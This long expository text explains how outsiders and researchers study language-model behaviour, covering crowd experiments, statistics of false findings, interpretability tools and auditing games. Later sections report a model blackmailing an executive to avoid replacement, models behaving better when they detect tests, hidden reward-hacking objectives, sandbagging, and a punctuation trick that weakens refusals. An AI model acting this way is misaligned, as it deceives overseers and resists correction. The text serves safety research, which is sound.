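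To estimate the real success rate, someone would need a list of puzzles that people wrote down when they first noticed them, before anyone knew the answer. They would then have to follow up every puzzle, including the boring ones, and count how many explanations correctly predicted the results of new tests.

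## Pooling the experiments of many outsiders

People who test a model's odd reply and give up have usually learned something, such as that a certain edit to the prompt made no difference. If they had pooled their results, they might have found the cause. But pooled results can mislead, depending on how people choose what to test and what to report.

### What larger numbers add

A crowd tries things that a single researcher wouldn't think of. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 students look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were much better quality. Someone with no connection to either country might never have made that comparison.

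Pooling runs also makes rare behaviours easier to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives a strange reply 1% of the time. Someone who runs the prompt 30 times has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of never seeing it, and may announce that the reports are false. If ten people pool 30 runs each, the chance that none of them sees it falls to 5%.

The number of screenshots, however, is a poor guide to how common a behaviour is, because few people post the ordinary replies and so nobody knows how many users tried the prompt. If 10,000 users each try that prompt once, about 100 will get the strange reply, and 100 screenshots look like strong evidence of a serious fault. There would be about as many screenshots if only 1,000 users had tried it and the rate was 10%. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2023), argues that one screenshot can be informative but can hardly ever settle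 anything except a very narrow claim.

### False findings and copied prompts

Suppose 200 people each test one edit that in fact has no effect, and each uses the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. The expected number who report an effect is

200 × 0.05 = 10

Suppose 200 people independently test different causes, none of which has a real effect, using a 5% significance threshold. On average, ten of them will find a false effect, even if they all do their experiments properly. If only those ten publish, readers see ten apparent causes and none of the 190 failures. The chance that none of the 200 finds a false effect is 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 28,000.

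Testing each reported effect once more, with fresh runs, leaves about 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 false findings. Also requiring the change to be in the same direction lowers that to 0.25.

In practice, some of the edits will have real effects. Suppose 20 of the 200 do, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The first round then produces 16 true findings and 9 false ones, so more than a third of the findings are wrong. Repeating those 25 tests once leaves about 13 true findings and 0.45 false ones, so only about 3% are wrong. But the two rounds together miss about seven of the 20 real effects.

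Repetition is less useful when everyone copies the same prompt. A hundred people who paste in a viral question can measure quite accurately how often that question produces the behaviour. They learn much less about whether other wordings produce it, because any peculiarity of the prompt affects all their results. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent results a group of n related ones is worth:

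n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of any two people in the group. With an illustrative ρ of 0.2, 100 people using the same prompt provide as much evidence as about 5 independent tests, and a million people would provide no more. If the 100 people split into ten groups, each with its own wording, they provide as much evidence as about 36 independent tests.

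People copy each other. Deng and colleagues showed their students worked examples. Students who viewed more of them filed more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but often submitted close variations on the examples. One student reported on "professional head-shots" right after viewing an example about professional hairstyles. The site also displayed which topics others had covered, and 12 of the 45 students said this led them to look at neglected ones. A public list of what people have tried might therefore reduce copying.

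### A record that others can use

Even careful experimenters often leave out details that others need. Duan, Li and Cai (2024), in *MacBehaviour*, complain that researchers put their instructions in different places, and that some ask all their questions in one conversation while others start a new conversation for each question. In a single conversation, the model processes its earlier answers along with each new question, which can change the result. Their software makes the experimenter specify which questions share a conversation, and it logs every response.

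A shared record of an experiment should include:

- the full transcript, with everything that came before the behaviour
- the exact model version, the date, and whether the tester used an app or the API
- the settings, such as temperature, and the system prompt if the tester knows it
- the number of runs, and how many of them showed the behaviour
- the edits that made no difference
- what the tester predicted before running each test
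- the result when someone else repeated it

People who share experiments are most likely to leave out failed attempts, predictions made beforehand, and repeat tests. Failed attempts matter because ten effects would be impressive from ten tests, but are what chance alone would produce from 200. A prediction is only useful if others can see that it came before the test, which posting it on a public forum is enough to show. The person who repeats the test should run the original prompt to check the rate, then try new wordings to check the explanation.

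The record also needs a precise claim. Trott asks experimenters to state which ability they are measuring, justify the test as a measure of it, and limit their conclusions to what the test supports. For example, "This model got this sum wrong in 18 of 20 runs" is much easier to check than "This model can't do arithmetic", which is almost certainly false. Other people can then find out how far the result generalises.

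### What organised projects have produced

Several projects have recruited outsiders on purpose, and they differ in whether they produced explanations or only collections of failures.

BIG-bench is a collection of tests for language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed its 204 tasks. Researchers later selected 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. By the time of *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), the latest models were scoring above 90% on these tasks, and developers had stopped reporting the results. The list of failures was out of date, and it had included no explanations that would have helped anyone predict which failures would disappear.

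The Inverse Scaling Prize asked for a more specific kind of failure. It offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, although they usually do better. Entrants sent in at least 300 examples of a task, along with results from GPT-3 models of different sizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task that exploited some quirk of GPT-3 would probably fail. Paid workers checked the answers marked as correct. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none won anything higher, partly because many didn't show that the failure would matter in the real world.

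McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the winning results:

- **Memorised text overrides the prompt.** Told to repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios", larger models were more likely to write "priors", much as GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others".
- **The model imitates bad patterns in its training text**, such as common errors in logic.
- **The model does an easier task that resembles the real one.** Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, it may answer as though the "not" were missing.
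- **Correct worked examples suggest the wrong rule.** In one task, every good bet in the examples happened to win, and larger models then judged a bad bet that won to be a good decision.

The researchers assigned these explanations after seeing the results, and the trends soon changed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and simply improved on one. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the four worsening trends flat or U-shaped.

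Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are just capable enough to do the easier, wrong task, while large ones can ignore it and do the right one. They call this explanation speculative and didn't test it. The recovery was incomplete, since on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, models instead improved with size at first and then got worse.

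McKenzie and colleagues thought that failures caused by easier tasks or misleading examples should disappear as models improve, but that the other two kinds were harder to predict. GPT-4's results fit this only loosely. It did very well on both tasks with misleading examples and poorly on one where the prompt conflicted with a famous quotation, but its results were mixed on one of the tasks where an easier task had caused the failure. A proper test would have required predicting the result for each task before anyone ran the larger model.

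Newer models still show the phenomenon. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger open-weight models did worse than smaller ones. The average gap on these problems is very large, but selecting problems because they show a gap tends to exaggerate it.

Deng and colleagues' students came closer to explaining individual results, at least in terms of the input. Of the 164 reports they submitted, 74% compared the outputs of different prompts, a simple form of counterfactual edit. The researchers then recruited 84 crowdworkers, who judged whether each report was clear and its complaint understandable but didn't rerun the prompts. Their agreement shows that other people also see the harm, but not how often the model produces it.

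The newest project, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), proposes a competition to predict when models will fail. Entrants write a program that receives a hard maths problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as renaming the variables or adding irrelevant details. The program has to predict whether the model will get most of the changed versions wrong. It can use the model's internals, its token probabilities or any black-box statistic. In early tests on one small model, where guessing would score 50%, a program that read the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and one that used signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time.

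Anyone can enter the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* and apply for computing time, according to its website. The organisers plan to publish the results in December 2026. The contest rewards accurate prediction on new inputs, which is a good test of an explanation, but a program can win without anyone knowing why the model fails. Any explanation will have to come from the entrants' short technical reports.

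The organisers' published examples also show how easily chance effects get into a list. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on a problem fell from 60% to 30% after they added typos. All the listed accuracies are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, the model went from six correct answers to three, which could easily be luck, especially in a list chosen to show drops. The organisers intend to exclude cases that aren't clear-cut from the contest itself.

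### Repeating a test on a model that has changed

Someone repeating the Inverse Scaling Prize experiments today could use GPT-2 and OPT, whose weights are public. But OpenAI has retired the original GPT-3 models, and Anthropic and DeepMind never released the models they contributed. Including these private models made the original results more convincing but harder to check.

Companies can also change a commercial chatbot's model or system prompt without changing the name that users see. When a second tester gets a different result, the first result may have been luck, or the product may have changed. APIs often provide dated versions, which are much better for experiments until the company withdraws them.

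Such a change is hard to interpret. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4 had become far worse at identifying prime numbers between its March and June versions, but their original test contained only primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added other numbers and found that the March version called nearly everything prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. The behaviour had changed a great deal, but there was little sign that either version could identify primes.

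Testers should run the original and edited prompts on the same day, so that an update is less likely to come between them. They can also rerun a few unrelated prompts whose usual results they know. If those results shift too, the product has probably changed. Running the same test on an open-weight model gives later researchers at least one version they can repeat exactly.

When companies withhold token probabilities, testers also have to run more queries. If a single token decides whether a behaviour occurs, a tester who can see that token's probability can measure a 1% rate in one query. Without it, the tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

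### Permission to test

Some experiments, such as asking a chatbot about car washes, break no rules. Others may violate the terms of use, which commonly forbid reverse engineering and attempts to get around safety measures. Someone who does either for research may lose their account or face legal threats. This risk matters most for experiments on dangerous behaviour, which outsiders also have the strongest reason to repeat.

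In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent bodies would help decide who qualifies, so that companies could not protect only the researchers they like. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also led by Longpre, added a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared channel for sending each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. The form could include much of the record described above.

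In 2026 this protection still depends largely on what each company chooses to promise. In January HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour commitment for AI research, but its clients don't have to adopt it. In the United States, the Copyright Office declined in 2024 to recommend exempting this kind of research from the law against bypassing digital locks, and the next round of exemptions isn't due until 2027. A company's promise also doesn't bind anyone else, such as a prosecutor.

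### What people add when agents can run the tests

An investigator agent can test thousands of edits. It can also produce far more false findings than a forum, since testing 10,000 edits that have no effect would give about 500 false findings at the 5% level. However, an agent can log every failed attempt, so researchers know how many tests it ran and can set a stricter threshold. For example, a threshold of 5% divided by 10,000 keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. People on a forum can't make this correction when they don't know how many others tried.

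Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gave 71 students 12 minutes to make a shopping assistant fail without help, and another 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, identified failures and drafted reports. About half the students did the assisted session first. The average success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it, although 35 students had no success in either session.

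Without the agents' help, the students as a group had already used every category of attack and tested for every type of failure at least once, so the agents didn't widen the range of attacks tried. With help, the average number of categories each student used rose from 2.5 to 3.3, although 33 of the 71 students used no more than before. The median number of students who used a given category rose from 10 to 21.5. The researchers defined the categories, so these counts would miss a new idea within an existing category.

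Working with agents also made the students' judgments less independent. The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, although the researchers counted only 51 attacks as successful. In 264 of the 275, the student chose the same type of failure as the agent. Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word, and one said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." When 71 people approve the same agent's conclusions, they provide much less evidence than if each had reached their own. An easy improvement would be to ask people to record their judgment before they see the agent's.

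People are probably most useful for deciding what is worth investigating. Even Karvonen and colleagues' automated system relied on human review and on prompts from real users. Users such as the student from Pakistan also have knowledge that an agent may not apply. Someone has to check the agents, too. The four professional AI evaluators interviewed by Park and colleagues wanted to know what an audit had covered, whether an attack still worked after a fix, and whether the auditing agents were reliable.

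It is unclear how long people will keep these advantages. Park and colleagues compared students with and without agents but didn't test agents working alone.

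## What looking inside the model adds

Black-box experiments produce only pairs of inputs and outputs, however many people or agents test a chatbot. An explanation based on these pairs may fail on inputs that nobody has tried. It may also be wrong about how the model computes its outputs, because two models can compute the same outputs in different ways. Access to the activations can sometimes show which way a model uses, and it occasionally helps predict how the model will behave on untried inputs.

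### What outputs leave undecided

The mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem in a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. He imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and watch what it does, but can't open it. The machine has a finite number of internal states, and each press moves it from one state to another.

Suppose one machine cycles through three states and lights its lamp at every third press. Another cycles through six states and lights its lamp at the third and sixth presses of each cycle. No series of presses can distinguish them. Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments, there is another machine that would give the same results in those experiments but a different result in some other one. For instance, a machine might match the first one for a thousand presses and then never light its lamp again.

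An experimenter who can reset a machine and knows the largest number of states it could have can rule out surprises in its behaviour with enough tests. A language model is also finite, but this helps little in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens.

Neural networks can learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face (9 + 5 = 2). They found two methods, both of which place each number on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°.

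The "clock" method adds the angles. The total is 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, which is where 2 sits. The "pizza" method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. This lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°. With θ for a number's angle, the methods give each candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

pizza: |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

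The extra factor in the pizza method doesn't depend on c, so it rarely changes which answer scores highest. The method fails only when a and b are opposite each other, like 3 and 9, because the halfway point is then the centre of the circle and has no direction. The networks used several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, which avoided this problem.

Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell the two methods apart. But the pizza method gives lower scores when a and b are far apart on the circle, so seeing the scores as well would provide a clue. Zhong and colleagues used this pattern as one of their tests. How much outsiders can infer therefore depends on how much of the output a company lets them see. Holtzman and Tan, who generally favour prompting, cite the difference between these methods as the sort of small difference that mechanistic interpretability is good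 at finding.

### Reading what a model represents

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. Three common tools read these lists without changing them.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from the model's activations alone. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain the method with a probe for truth. Researchers run sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" through the model, record the activations at one layer, and label each set of activations by whether its sentence is true or false. They train the probe on these examples and test it on new sentences. If it does well, that layer contains information that can be used to tell whether a sentence is true.

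It is harder to show that the information is about truth. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe might instead detect what experts widely believe, which would match the labels nearly as well. One well-known probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". Later studies found more general signs of truth in larger models, though one concluded that two directions in the activations were needed rather than one.

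Probe results also depend on the categories the researcher chooses. In studies of a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces gave very different results from probes for the current player's and the opponent's pieces.

The second tool, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the scoring formula from the seahorse example to the hidden state at an earlier layer ℓ:

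score_ℓ(t) = h_ℓ · w_t

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the internal state at an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there, and repeating it at every layer shows when the eventual answer becomes the top prediction. The method assumes that earlier layers use the same format as the last one. When they don't, the lens shows meaningless tokens, even if the layer contains the relevant information. A variant called the tuned lens learns a translation from each layer's format into the last layer's.

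Both tools require the researcher to choose in advance what to look for, whether it's a property or a token. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to avoid this. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of which are zero for any given token, and then to reconstruct x from them:

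f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises heavy use of features. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

The labels can easily be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related tool on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, so any feature labelled "say 'during'" would have stood for something narrower. A broad feature can also develop gaps when narrower features cover some of its cases, so a feature labelled "U.S. cities" might be active for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. Barez and colleagues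 add that the features can change when researchers retrain the same kind of autoencoder from a different random starting point.

None of these tools shows that the model uses the information they detect, because a model may contain information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect its answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

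### Changing what a model represents

The simplest method is activation patching, in which an experimenter copies activations from one run into another, as in the earlier example of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching one layer and one token position at a time maps where the difference between the two prompts affects the output.

Patching is the internal counterpart of a counterfactual prompt edit, and it has some of the same weaknesses. If two parts of a model can each produce the answer, patching only one may not change the output. A patch can also create a combination of activations that no real prompt would produce, in which case the model's response may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

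Patching shows that a place in the model matters, but not how the steps connect. Circuit tracing attempts to do this for a single prompt:

1. **Build a replacement.** Researchers train a tool called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each token. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what those parts will output instead of copying activations.
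2. **Match the original.** They run the prompt and add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the real model. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
3. **Measure the connections.** The effect of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The result is a network of features called an attribution graph.
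4. **Simplify.** They remove the features and connections with little influence on the output, then group similar features by hand.
5. **Intervene.** They suppress or boost the features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the first four describe the replacement. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". A probe could have shown that Haiku represents Texas while it reads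 the prompt, but only the swap shows that the answer depends on that representation. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was not the only one.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition shows most clearly how much a model's description of its method can differ from its internal computation. Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

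Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer and found two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where Haiku gave its explanation, so Haiku hadn't switched to the school method there.

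As with other self-explanations, the mismatch probably comes from training. Haiku learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, but it learned to add by whatever method produced correct predictions. Its reply therefore describes a valid way to add, but not the one it used. The mismatch might not have occurred if Haiku had written out the sum digit by digit before answering, because the written steps would have been part of the computation.

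Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by intervening on each. When they suppressed the features for the 6 at the end of 36, Haiku confidently answered 98. The estimate was unchanged, but the last digit was what the model would get by adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The better evidence for the two paths is that suppressing a last digit mostly didn't affect the estimate, and suppressing the estimates didn't affect the last digit.

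An outsider could use Haiku's mistakes to cast doubt on the school method, but Haiku almost never gets two-digit sums wrong, so there are few mistakes to study. Some mistakes would also fit both methods. If Haiku answered 85 instead of 95, the cause could be a missed carry in the school method. It could also be a bad estimate in the parallel method, because if the estimate slips from 92 to 88, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85. The outsider would need enough errors on sums with nothing to carry. For example, a bad estimate could turn 32 + 41 into 83, but a missed carry could not.

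An outsider would have been even less likely to find out where else Haiku uses these features. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, at a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 can be worked out by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

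Some networks add differently. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer model trained only to add and found that it computes each digit in a separate stream. Knowing how one model adds is therefore a poor guide to how another does, even when both give the right answers.

### Where circuit tracing falls short

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Famous puzzles about chatbots are selected in the same way, but these researchers also report roughly how often they failed.

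Much of the difficulty comes from the replacement. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only half of a set of fairly difficult cases. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was about 22%. The corrections added in the second step make the activations match exactly on the prompt under study, but nobody can interpret those corrections. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malicious code written in scrambled letters, corrections accounted for nearly everything at those letters, and they couldn't find where the refusal came from.

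The method also doesn't explain why the attention patterns form. When Haiku was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because information had moved from the correct option to the answer. It didn't show how the model had recognised that option as correct, which is what most people would want explained.

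A replacement model might match the original's outputs perfectly but compute them differently, like Moore's two lamps. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. They also usually tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which can make results look stronger, just as reporting only the best of many prompt edits does. Lindsey and colleagues, however, fixed their labels before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust their explanation to fit the results.

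### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the hardest case for experiments that rely on prompting. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will just show more good behaviour.

A prompt can reveal that it is part of an experiment, and language models can notice. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Holtzman and Tan wrote in the same year that language models "do not suffer from observer effects". This is true in one respect, since a model in a new conversation doesn't remember earlier experiments, whereas a human subject would.

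A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and recognising one may not change its behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) offers some evidence on the second point. Claude Opus 4 played an email assistant at a fictional company and had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The prompt asked it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was a test. This is only a correlation. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested for a causal effect by altering models' written reasoning. Covert rule-breaking became more common when they removed remarks about being tested.

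The problem had grown by 2026. When Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment from the results without a lot more work. Friedman and Duede, who otherwise argue for studying behaviour, also acknowledge that experiments have to account for models that behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. Holtzman and Tan's claim is therefore wrong for tests of dangerous behaviour. It may still be nearly right for questions about car washes, because a model has no obvious reason to answer them differently in a test. Even there, the model might recognise a famous trick question from its training text.

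Outsiders can make their prompts more realistic and compare versions with and without obvious signs of a test. Telling the model that the situation is real doesn't solve the problem, because a test could include the same sentence. Outsiders also can't rely on the model's output to show when it is treating a prompt as a test.

With white-box access, researchers can try to remove the recognition itself. They average the activations for prompts that look like tests, subtract the average for prompts that look like real use, and call the difference v. While the model runs, they change each hidden state h to

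h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. If the model then behaves worse on the same prompt, its good behaviour probably depended in part on recognising the test. Anthropic did this kind of experiment before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and when the researchers suppressed internal representations related to this, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases.

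No prompt could have provided this evidence, but it has its own confounds. Prompts that look like tests also tend to be more artificial and more dramatic, so v may partly represent those properties. Any large change to the activations can also disrupt a model, so researchers should compare the result with the effects of same-sized changes in random directions.

It also helps to try the method on a model whose behaviour is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained an open-weight model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code mainly when it recognised a test. They then calculated v from the model before this training. Subtracting v made the trained model write code as it would for real users, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This shows that the method can work, at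 least on a harmless habit that researchers had trained into the model.

### Which should come first

Friedman and Duede argue that findings about a model's internals need grounding in behaviour, mainly when researchers look inside the model for beliefs, desires or intentions. Suppose a probe shows that a model represents a statement as true. The model might believe it, or might only accept it for the task at hand, as a lawyer accepts a client's story. Philosophers distinguish the two because acceptance can change with what is at stake, whereas belief should change only with the evidence. A probe at one layer can't tell them apart, but experiments that vary the stakes and the evidence might.

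One example comes from neuroscience research on fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish's brains by applying signals to the whole body. Observations of the fish hunting then showed that such signals are mainly for communication, and that prey produce much more local ones. These observations led researchers to apply local signals, and they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

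*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, is about what an auditor needs to find a model's faults. Black-box tests can miss any failure that the auditor doesn't think to provoke. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that the tests didn't reveal, and can examine its internal representations. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents and training data, which would have helped with the goblins more than any tool for reading activations.

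The view that internal evidence is hard to interpret without behaviour is compatible with the view that behaviour alone isn't enough. Friedman and Duede accept that internal research is worth pursuing, and Casper and colleagues don't propose that auditors stop testing outputs. They disagree about where most of the effort should go, and the answer depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know when a chatbot gives bad advice should start with prompts. An auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only when observed has a much stronger need for access to its weights.

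In defence of prompting, Holtzman and Tan make the bolder claim that interpretability has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. Lindsey and colleagues provide at least one good counterexample. They expected Haiku to choose each rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, but found that it sometimes plans ahead. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. Replacing those features with ones for "green" changed how the second line was likely to end, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found such plans in about half the poems they examined.

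Each approach also gives researchers ideas for the other. While studying a trick that got Haiku to begin answering a dangerous request, Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the model tended to start refusing at the beginning of a new sentence. They therefore predicted that asking it not to use punctuation would delay the refusal, which made the trick somewhat more effective. Anyone could have run that prompt, but few would have thought of it. In the other direction, Ameisen and colleagues' graphs show only active features, so they can't show that a missing one mattered. To find features that normally stop Haiku from inventing facts, they used a counterfactual prompt edit, comparing a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about a made-up person called Michael Batkin.

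### What outsiders can do themselves

Outsiders can use most of these methods on open-weight models, often without a powerful computer. The public website Neuronpedia lets people look up features from several open models, read the texts that activate them, and see how the output changes when they boost or suppress one. It can also generate attribution graphs in the browser. People who can program may prefer the library described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, which traces a prompt, then lets the user set any feature to a chosen value.

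These tools only work on models for which someone has already trained transcoders or sparse autoencoders, and most of those models are small. Researchers can study larger models through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project based at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF runs large open-weight models on shared computers, so researchers can send it code that reads or changes activations during a run without hosting the model themselves. This is enough for probes, the logit lens and patching.

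The car-wash question would be a good first project. Li and colleagues measured how distance affects the answer in open-weight models, but not which internal computations are responsible. An outsider could look for those as follows:

1. Choose an open-weight model that answers "walk", and record log p(walk) − log p(drive) at several distances.
2. Run a matched prompt with a distance long enough that the model answers "drive".
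3. Copy activations from the long-distance run into the short-distance run, one layer and position at a time, and note where the score falls most.
4. Repeat this with a prompt about a coffee shop. If the same places matter, the model probably processes distance in the same way for both errands.
5. Predict the effect of a patch at a distance that hasn't been part of the experiment, write the prediction down, and test it.

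As a control, the experimenter should also patch between two prompts that differ in something irrelevant, such as the name of the street. If that lowers the score as much, the patches are probably just disrupting the model.

A successful result would explain part of the error in that model. A commercial chatbot might still make the mistake for a different reason, since networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. Outsiders can check whether both models respond to the same prompt edits, and if they do, the explanation becomes more plausible for the chatbot too. But outsiders couldn't repeat the patch on the chatbot, because they don't have access to its weights.

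## Direct comparisons of prompting and internal tools

Someone who can patch a model's activations can run more kinds of experiment than someone who can only edit prompts, but may not explain the model's behaviour any better. To compare the two approaches, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. The auditing game is one source of such cases. One group trains a behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The organisers can give investigators different tools and compare how often they succeed.

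### Games with human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from reward models (the programs that grade outputs during training), even by exploiting their errors, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

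The result favours white-box access, but only four teams took part, and the losing team may just have been less skilled or less lucky. The winners also had the training data, which included documents about the planted behaviour, so a team could find the answer by searching them without examining the model's activations. We therefore can't tell from the game how much the interpretability tools contributed. In a UK study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

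Games like these are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again and there aren't many experts to recruit. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic replaced the human teams with investigator agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective from Marks and colleagues' game 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early idea. When the company ran many in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

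Anthropic reports that both interpretability and training-data search were key to winning. However, the company also used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on a new one. A single hidden objective also can't show which tools work best in general.

### Models that keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared black-box and white-box tools on three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a word, such as "gold", but would never say it. A second followed an instruction hidden in coded text in its prompt. A third answered as though it knew whether the user was male or female, but denied knowing.

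A small language model acted as the investigator and had to guess the secret from one of the secret-keeper's replies and the output of one tool. When the secret-keeper answered ordinary questions, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders generally helped. Information from the same model before it was trained to keep the secret mostly didn't help, which suggests that the tools were detecting something the training had added.

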